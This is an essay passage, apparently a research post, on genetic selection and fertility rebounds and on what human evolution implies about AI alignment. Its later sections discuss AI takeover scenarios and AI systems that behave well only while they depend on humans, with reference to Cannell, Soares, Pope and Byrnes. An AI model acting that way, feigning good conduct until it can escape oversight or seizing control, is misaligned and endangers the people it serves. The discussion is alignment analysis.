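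An earlier forecast from the same research programme was more clearly wrong. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2013) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase to above replacement level. They reasoned that the shocks of modern life had temporarily made fertility more heritable, and that traits leading people to have few or no children would eventually disappear. More than a decade later, fertility is lower in most of these countries.

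These failures don't show that selection has stopped. Selection might have added 0.1 children per woman since 2010 while something else subtracted 0.3, and nobody can observe what birth rates would have been without selection. In *Fertility is going to go up*, Jason Collins replies to people who attribute fertility to policies and incentives. He argues that if people respond differently to the same policy, partly because of their genes, selection will favour those who respond by having more children.

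The record shows that selection has a small effect on birth rates compared with other influences, at least over a few decades. A forecast based only on selection is therefore a poor guide to actual fertility, even if its estimate of selection is correct.

### Role models and new ways of life

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, tried to explain both the fall in fertility and a later recovery with one model. In the model, people inherit a preference for a large or small family from their parents, but they can act on it only if someone in a randomly chosen set of role models already lives that way. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that 80% of the model's starting population prefers small families.

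The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) describes a scenario in which fertility falls and then rises again over 25 generations. At first everyone has a large family, because there is nobody to learn anything else from. Once a few people start having small families, others who would have preferred this all along copy them, and fertility falls quickly. But people who prefer small families pass that preference on to fewer children, so the descendants of those who prefer large families become a growing share of the population and fertility rises again.

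A hypothetical example shows how fast selection could raise birth rates. Suppose that everyone can now live as they prefer, that women who prefer small families average 0.75 surviving daughters and other women average 1.25, and that every daughter shares her mother's preference.

| Generation | Prefer large families | Prefer small families | Total | Daughters per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.85 |
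| 1 | 25 | 60 | 85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 31 | 45 | 76 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 39 | 34 | 73 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 76 | 14 | 91 | 1.17 |

The population shrinks by about a quarter, then starts growing again in the third generation, even though no woman has changed her preferences.

In Kolk and colleagues' second model, new ways of life keep appearing, and some children have different preferences from their parents. Fertility still falls and then rises, but it doesn't return to its original level. They conclude that low fertility can persist only if new ways of life that reduce childbearing keep appearing in quick succession.

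That condition may not be hard to meet. Collins and Page list women's entry into paid work, higher incomes, lower child mortality and better contraception as possible past shocks, and suggest that robotics or immersive virtual reality could be future ones. They reply that a new shock would have to differ in kind from the old ones, because the growing part of the population is made up of people who kept having children despite the earlier shocks. Their reply holds only if resistance to one influence carries over to others. For example, a woman who still wanted children when the contraceptive pill was available might never meet a partner if young people stop going out.

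Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, object more generally to treating the decline as irreversible and call for demographers to take evolution into account. They are right that demographers need to justify projecting low fertility for centuries. But anyone who predicts a recovery also needs to justify assuming that culture will stay the same.

### A population that shrinks although fertility runs in families

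Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed that the takeover in the table above isn't guaranteed. Their model also has high-fertility and low-fertility women, but some daughters grow up to be unlike their mothers. Let F<sub>H</sub> be the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has and p the share of them who become high-fertility women too. If no daughters switch in the other direction, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

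p × F<sub>H</sub> < 1

If women in a group average 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters stay in the group, its growth factor is 0.96, so it shrinks even though its fertility is above replacement.

In their main numerical example, daughters switch both ways. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom take after them. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, 75% of whom take after them. Whatever the starting mixture, the population settles at about 755 high-fertility women in every 1,000. The next generation then looks like this:

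| | 755 high-fertility mothers | 245 low-fertility mothers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughters | 906 | 81 | 987 |
| Of whom high-fertility | 725 | 20 | 745 |
| Of whom low-fertility | 181 | 61 | 242 |

The population keeps falling by about 1.3% per generation, even though fertility runs in families. Daughters of high-fertility mothers have 1.03 daughters on average, while daughters of low-fertility mothers have only 0.55. Large families do not take over, so the correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility is not enough to predict that they will.

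However, a small change in the example's numbers would reverse the result. At that rate the population would take more than fifty generations to halve, and it would grow if high-fertility mothers kept 82% of their daughters instead of 80%. The condition can also favour growth, as in a strict sect whose women raise three daughters each. Up to two-thirds of those daughters could leave without the sect shrinking. If a fifth left in each generation, a sect of 500,000 people would pass a billion in about 240 years, provided that its way of life survived such growth.

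The model also fits cultural inheritance better than genetic inheritance. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that fixed chances of switching are incompatible with standard genetics. A daughter who leaves her mother's church still carries the alleles she inherited, and if those alleles raise fertility wherever they occur, selection will keep making them more common. Arenberg and colleagues give other examples, including one with two sexes and random matching, in which the chance of inheriting high fertility depends on how common it is and the population still shrinks. These examples show that decline is possible, but not that it is likely.

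Their more serious challenge to a genetic rebound is that high fertility may not last. They compared the number of children women had by age 30, using surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries with nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. Among women born between 1950 and 1989, the number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Later childbearing doesn't explain this, since the number of children women had by older ages fell too.

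In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. By contrast, the fertility of Jewish women in Israel has risen since the 1990s.

If even the higher-fertility group drops below replacement, selection can make it dominant without making the population grow. Collins and Page's model cannot represent this because it does not include the number of children people want. Arenberg and colleagues point out that the model implies constantly rising fertility in rich countries, contrary to the trend of the preceding half-century.

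### The effect so far

The economist Tom Vogl measured how much the inheritance of family size, by any route, has already affected birth rates. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used surveys from 40 developing countries that asked women about their siblings as well as their children. The calculation resembles the breeder's equation:

Δ = β V / f

V and f still describe the mothers' family sizes, but β is now the observed slope between a woman's number of siblings and her number of children, whether the connection comes from genes, schooling or religion. Δ is how much average fertility exceeds what it would be if every mother had been equally represented among the next generation's parents.

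In countries where fertility was below three children per woman, this effect raised it by about 4%, or roughly 0.1 children. Where fertility was above four, the effect averaged about zero. Collins and Page's figure of 0.3 children per generation is about three times the effect Vogl observed in the low-fertility countries.

Bolivia shows why the effect is absent early in the transition. Among women born between 1945 and 1954, those with more siblings had no more children by age 25 than other women. Better-off parents used to have the larger families, and their many daughters stayed in school longer and then had few children. By the generation born between 1975 and 1983, large families were mostly poor and less educated, and each extra sibling was associated with 0.08 more children. Between these generations, the effect on average fertility rose from slightly negative to between 6% and 9%.

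Much of the effect Vogl measured therefore came from education, and such an effect doesn't necessarily accumulate. If the daughters of large families begin to get as much schooling as others, that part of the effect disappears in a generation. Genetic change would last longer, but Vogl's data can't show how much of the effect is genetic.

The link between parents' and children's family sizes doesn't always strengthen as fertility falls. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after controls for social background, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most studies of other rich countries have found it stable or growing.

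### Hanson's question about timing

In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether selection will soon raise birth rates. Selection did not visibly reverse falling birth rates during the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires, or during the last few centuries, so he finds it suspicious that selection would become strong enough to do so just now, though he accepts that it might.

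A co-author of the 2019 model replied in the comments that the UN had built falling population into its forecasts by assuming below-replacement fertility, and that the model was meant to add a force acting against the fall. It was fair to ask whether that force would be enough to lift fertility above replacement. But anyone who expects a long decline driven by culture must also explain how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates over generations.

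Research on heritability better explains the timing. Danish twin data put the heritability of family size near zero before the demographic transition, and Vogl's surveys suggest that family size often stops running in families when the transition begins. If so, selection on the wish for children would have had little heritable variation to act on in ancient Rome or early in the modern decline. It could have become important only after most couples could choose how many children to have, which in most countries was no more than two or three generations ago.

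This removes much of the suspicion but leaves the forecast largely untested. It also means the forecast depends on heritability staying at its present level, though the Danish figure rose, fell and rose again within about a century.

### How long a rebound would take

The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how long selection alone would take to raise birth rates. Suppose a country has 1.5 children per woman and needs 2.1 to replace its population, with generations of 30 years. The table uses both ends of the plausible range of heritability and both figures for the spread of family sizes.

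| Heritability | V / f | Children added per generation | Years to reach 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 320 |

Generations would shrink by a little over a third before they stopped shrinking in the fastest case, and by more than four-fifths in the slowest. Humanity would survive either decline.

Culture can change fertility much faster than selection does. Singapore's fertility rate fell by 0.37 within a decade, more than selection would restore in a generation even at the fastest rate in the table. World fertility has been falling by about 0.03 a year, three times as fast as selection would raise it by Collins and Page's estimate. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* attributes the speed of the first fall in fertility largely to social and economic causes. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will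 Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* concludes that a new change in people's surroundings could cancel or outweigh a rebound.

Ideas can spread faster than alleles because people learn them from friends, teachers and strangers as well as from parents. Denton, Kendal and Ihara (2023) modelled how habits that reduce fertility can spread in this way. People who adopt such a habit have fewer children to pass it on to, but other people's children can still learn it.

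Recent work gives little support to the idea of an early recovery in birth rates. In a 2026 commentary, the demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois conclude that the available data do not show fertility rebounding as societies develop, according to IIASA, their research institute in Austria. They are arguing against a rebound caused by prosperity, so their evidence doesn't rule out one caused by selection. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) predicts that government incentives will raise low birth rates only slightly.

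Henneberg and Rühli predict a decline in fecundity, which would be an evolutionary change in the opposite direction. Their timetable is not credible, but fecundity could decline while selection strengthens the desire for children. A population could then come to want more children while needing more medical help to have them.

### What a rebound would prove

If selection raised birth rates again, this would suggest that the motives of people alive today do not serve their fitness well, though someone who defends the argument from human numbers might take it as proof that human motives do serve fitness. Selection can raise fertility only if people differ genetically in how many children they have, and if those with more than the average pass on more of their alleles. If nearly everyone's motives already led to the number of children that was best for their fitness, there would be little of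 this variation for selection to act on.

A genetic rebound would therefore mean that many people's inherited motives had stopped serving fitness when conditions changed, and that selection was replacing them. In the table of large and small families, fertility recovers because the descendants of women who prefer small families fall from 80% of the population to about 16%, without their motives ever serving fitness again.

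A rebound in birth rates would support a different claim, that selection brings motives back into line with fitness in the long run. This is a reasonable way to interpret the idea that evolved motives track fitness, since a proxy that selection repairs whenever it fails is more reliable than one that stays broken. But the claim is about lineages over centuries, so we can infer little from it about the motives of any particular generation. It also requires conditions to stay similar for long enough that selection can catch up. If new ways of life arrive every twenty years and selection needs a hundred to adapt people to each, motives could lag behind permanently even though selection never stops.

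Selection could raise birth rates again without making people want more children. If careless people have more unplanned births, for example, selection could make people worse at using contraception.

Birth rates could also recover without selection. If cheaper housing or childcare let couples have the third child they already wanted, the rise would suggest that circumstances had blocked sound motives. It would therefore support the claim that human motives still serve fitness better than a rise caused by selection would. Swedish women's experience of combining careers with children makes this kind of recovery plausible for some countries.

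Family records could help distinguish these cases. If conditions had improved, women from both small and large families should have more children. If selection were responsible, much of the rise should disappear when researchers gave every family in the earlier generation equal weight, as Vogl did. Researchers would then need twin or DNA studies to tell whether the families whose share of the population grew had passed on alleles or a way of life.

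## What the record can say about trained AI systems

Suppose that humans are a demographic success because of their evolved motives. Cannell thinks this is good news about AI, because Soares had used human evolution to argue that AI systems will stop pursuing what their makers intended once they become capable enough.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* compares natural selection to the AI industry, human brains to AI systems, and genetic fitness to whatever people value. AI that caused human extinction would score zero by human values, just as a species that became too clever to reproduce would score zero on fitness. The evolution of human intelligence could have ended that way, but humanity's fitness score rose enormously. Cannell concludes that a mind's goals can differ from the standard that shaped it without causing a catastrophe, and that AI development should succeed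 to a similar degree if it works similarly.

### Many systems or one

In a comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell argues that if power is spread over many AI systems whose goals are on average even slightly aligned with humanity's, the population of systems approaches full alignment as it grows. Cannell doesn't expect every system to share its makers' values, just as not every person wants descendants.

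A simple model shows when this works. Suppose each system's goals pull with strength 0.1 towards human values and strength 1 in some unrelated direction. When N systems act together, the unrelated pulls partly cancel, and their average strength falls to 1/√N. The table shows how closely the combined pull matches human values, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In the last column, the systems also share a pull of strength 0.5 in a wrong direction, perhaps because of a common flaw in their training.

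| Number of systems | Independent errors only | With a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.20 |

As with human motives, averaging does not remove shared errors. A million copies of one model all have the same flaws, so for this purpose they count as one system. Different models trained on similar text by similar methods probably share some flaws too.

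Cannell accepts that the inference weakens if one AI system could take over alone, and compares this to a medieval person gaining control of the world by magic. Cannell gives a 50 to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well on genetic fitness, and considers the remaining 10 to 50% chance of failure high. But Cannell thinks a takeover by one AI system is unlikely, partly because engineers choose designs much better than chance would, which should make extreme failures rarer.

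### Two thresholds for success

Whether humans count as a success depends on the comparison, which could be with extinction or with the best they could have done. A commenter on Cannell's essay guessed that even if people kept control of AI, the future would achieve only about 1% of what was possible by evolution's standard, and called this a failure. Cannell replied that nobody calls the world's richest person a failure for having $100 billion when the most anyone could own might be $100 trillion.

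Present birth rates also count as a success compared with extinction, but as a failure compared with what people could achieve. Women have about 2.3 children each, and without family planning they might have around ten. If equal shares of the children survive, the lower rate produces only about 1% as many descendants as the higher one after three generations.

Cannell has a good reason to use the lower threshold, since the warnings Cannell is answering are that AI will kill everyone, not that it will deprive people of 99% of the best possible future. But survival is a poor guide to whether people would be happy with the outcome. Cattle pass Cannell's test, and so would a future in which AI systems kept billions of people for the systems' own purposes.

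Under the higher threshold, a small mismatch can matter a lot. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares considers the reply that people care about having children, which seems close to caring about fitness. Soares answers that small differences between goals grow when a capable system pursues its own goals strongly. This is plausible for fitness, since a couple who love children may still stop at two, but the argument doesn't show that every mismatch would be fatal.

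### Why survival is weak evidence

People could only find themselves in a species that has not died out, so human survival says less about the odds than it seems to. Suppose that intelligent species die out through failed motives either 10% or 90% of the time, and that both rates seem equally likely at first. If an outside observer picked one such species at random and found that it had survived, the probability of the lower rate would rise from 50% to 90%. But whichever rate is correct, anyone who asks the question belongs to a species that still exists. On this reasoning, people should leave the probability at 50%. (Some philosophers favour hypotheses that predict more observers, which would bring the figure back to 90%.)

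Cannell acknowledges this problem, but points to the missing ruins of earlier intelligent species. The strength of this evidence depends on how often intelligence evolves. Suppose a planet like Earth would have had three earlier intelligent species on average, and each that failed left ruins we could find. The chance of finding no ruins would be 74% at the lower failure rate and 7% at the higher one, so their absence would be strong evidence that failure is rare. If the average were one species per hundred planets, the chances would be 99.9% and 99.1%, and the absence of ruins would be almost no evidence either way. We also see no sign of earlier species that succeeded, which suggests that intelligence is rare, although a successful species might have prevented humans from evolving.

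Cannell also suggests in a footnote that successful civilisations would run many simulations of their own history, so an observer is more likely to be in a history that leads to success. This argument depends on a prediction about the distant future, but Cannell insists on using only historical evidence when critics make predictions of their own.

### One case, observed early

A species heading for extinction would still have members who could ask these questions until its last generations. Humans are also the only known case, and we don't yet know how it will turn out.

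TekhneMakre expects human fitness to become very low once people have enough power to get what they want without having children. At present, every long-lasting human project needs new people to continue it. If people could live indefinitely or move their minds into computers, they would lose that reason to reproduce. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre actively hopes for an end to the conditions in which copies of DNA multiply.

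Cannell calls it circular to count such a future as evidence. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated intentions are historical evidence of what they intend, which is fair, though intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour. Cannell also hopes that people will eventually pursue something other than endless multiplication, but argues that computers could preserve the information in DNA and copy it many times.

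Whether that would count as success depends on how one describes the original standard. According to a comment on Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), past selection fits both "genes made of DNA" and "genes made of anything", and neither description is the correct one. The AI case is different because people, unlike natural selection, have intentions and can state them. If an AI system replaced them with simulations, they could object that this was not what they wanted.

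An AI system's early record might mislead people in a similar way. A system that relies on humans for electricity, chips and repairs has a reason to keep them alive whatever its goals. Its good behaviour while it needs them would therefore be limited evidence about what it would do once it could manage without them.

### Correcting mistakes

Natural selection keeps acting on each human generation. Cannell argues that the alleles of people who consciously want descendants would become more common if other motives failed too often. Such a correction could produce a fertility rebound, but it works only if some lineages survive while others fail. If an AI system killed everyone, no developers would be left to learn from the mistake.

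AI developers, however, can correct a system much sooner. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that evolution does not correct habits that will reduce a person's fitness while the person is learning them. A summary of Pope's views in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives the example of ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against a taste for it. But developers who see an AI system do something they dislike can train it not to.

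*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to selective breeding. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its performance. A farmer who wants docile cattle can breed from the calm animals, and developers can likewise select for a particular result. But a farmer can only select against aggression that the cattle show, and developers have the same difficulty with behaviour that doesn't appear during training.

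TekhneMakre accepts that if people could keep fixing bad results and building on good ones, they might eventually get AI that does what they really want. The danger is that their everyday methods for choosing improvements could produce a very powerful system before then.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes two ways developers can correct a system: testing it before release and supervising it while it runs. Byrnes supports testing but doubts that it can give much confidence, because a system that keeps learning will find options that were not in the tests. Byrnes considers supervision more important, since natural selection had nothing like it, but questions whether people could keep up with a system that makes discoveries on its own.

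### The case for dropping the comparison

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the January 2026 post, argues that the comparison with evolution might have been useful in 2005 but is now out of date, because researchers can study how trained AI systems behave in new situations. It compares this to estimating war casualties. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because even poor evidence about that war is more informative.

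The post also points out that evolution shapes a genome, from which each brain must develop and learn, while training shapes the AI system directly. A genome may be unable to specify an abstract goal such as "maximise genetic fitness" in the brains that grow from it. Evolution's failure to instil that goal is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail to give an AI system the goals they want.

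Pope makes a related argument about learning. At two updates a second, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one small change to the population. Pope also treats each new brain as a fresh training run. Modern people's brains are trained in the modern environment, rather than trained in one environment and then used in another. A child learns to like ice cream by eating it, which tells us little about how a finished AI model would react to something that wasn't in its training data.

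Pope recommends studying AI development directly. The essay lists eight methods of aligning AI systems and eleven recent advances in capability. Pope suggests testing each of the 88 pairs to see whether the advance makes the method less effective. Pope expects some interference, but thinks ordinary engineering can usually deal with it.

If Pope is right, Cannell's reassuring conclusion is as weak as Soares's warning. In a reply to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence*, Pope rejects attempts to defend evolution as a useful analogy for other aspects of AI development. He also disagrees with Cannell about humans, seeing "near-total misalignment" between human values and genetic fitness. But neither thinks human evolution is a reason to expect AI systems to go wrong.

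Pope raises strong objections to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe from human history. Evolution is still somewhat relevant, because it shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that pursue another. The January 2026 post accepts this weaker claim.

### The defence

Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky use the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the economist Robin Hanson summarises it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they argue that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception, and they argue that people can't predict what today's AI systems will want when they are much more powerful either.

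This argument is about whether wants are predictable, so the size of the human population does not refute it. People could have unexpected tastes and still become very numerous. But unpredictable wants aren't necessarily dangerous, so Soares and Yudkowsky need a further argument to connect them to human extinction. Part of that argument, as Soares explained in an interview with Clearer Thinking, is that an AI system that did not care about people could kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends.

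The *Resources for Chapter 4* of Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists, among the questions the chapter covers, how gradient descent differs from natural selection and what this implies about AI systems' wants. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimistic character defends comparing evolution to AI training by saying that evolution is the only known case of one optimisation process producing a general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent don't affect the lesson. But a single case can't show how often such a process goes wrong, and evolution doesn't closely resemble AI training just because it is the only example.

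Byrnes largely agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training, but thinks human history is still informative. He imagines a designer called Ev who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa, and then left them alone. Ev represents the programmers, and a person's lifetime of learning represents the training of an AI system. If Ev returned today, people would still eat when hungry and care about their families, but Ev would probably not have expected video games, appetite-suppressing drugs or hormonal contraception. Byrnes uses the story to show that minds can surprise their designer by inventing new options. He thinks there is no answer to whether Ev would be pleased, because that depends on what Ev wanted, and Ev is fictional.

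Byrnes also wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not yet generate new ideas, judge them and keep building on the good ones without outside help, as humans had done over thousands of years. On this view, the good behaviour of those models could not show how a system with that ability would behave. A commenter replied that models learn about human values in far more detail than Ev's simple drives provided, and that developers can fix problems as they appear if progress is gradual.

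AI has advanced a great deal since then, including in mathematics. The progress in mathematics doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because software can check a proof but not a judgement about ethics or military strategy. But researchers can now study systems much closer to the kind Byrnes had in mind, and the behaviour of those systems is better evidence about AI than human population growth is.
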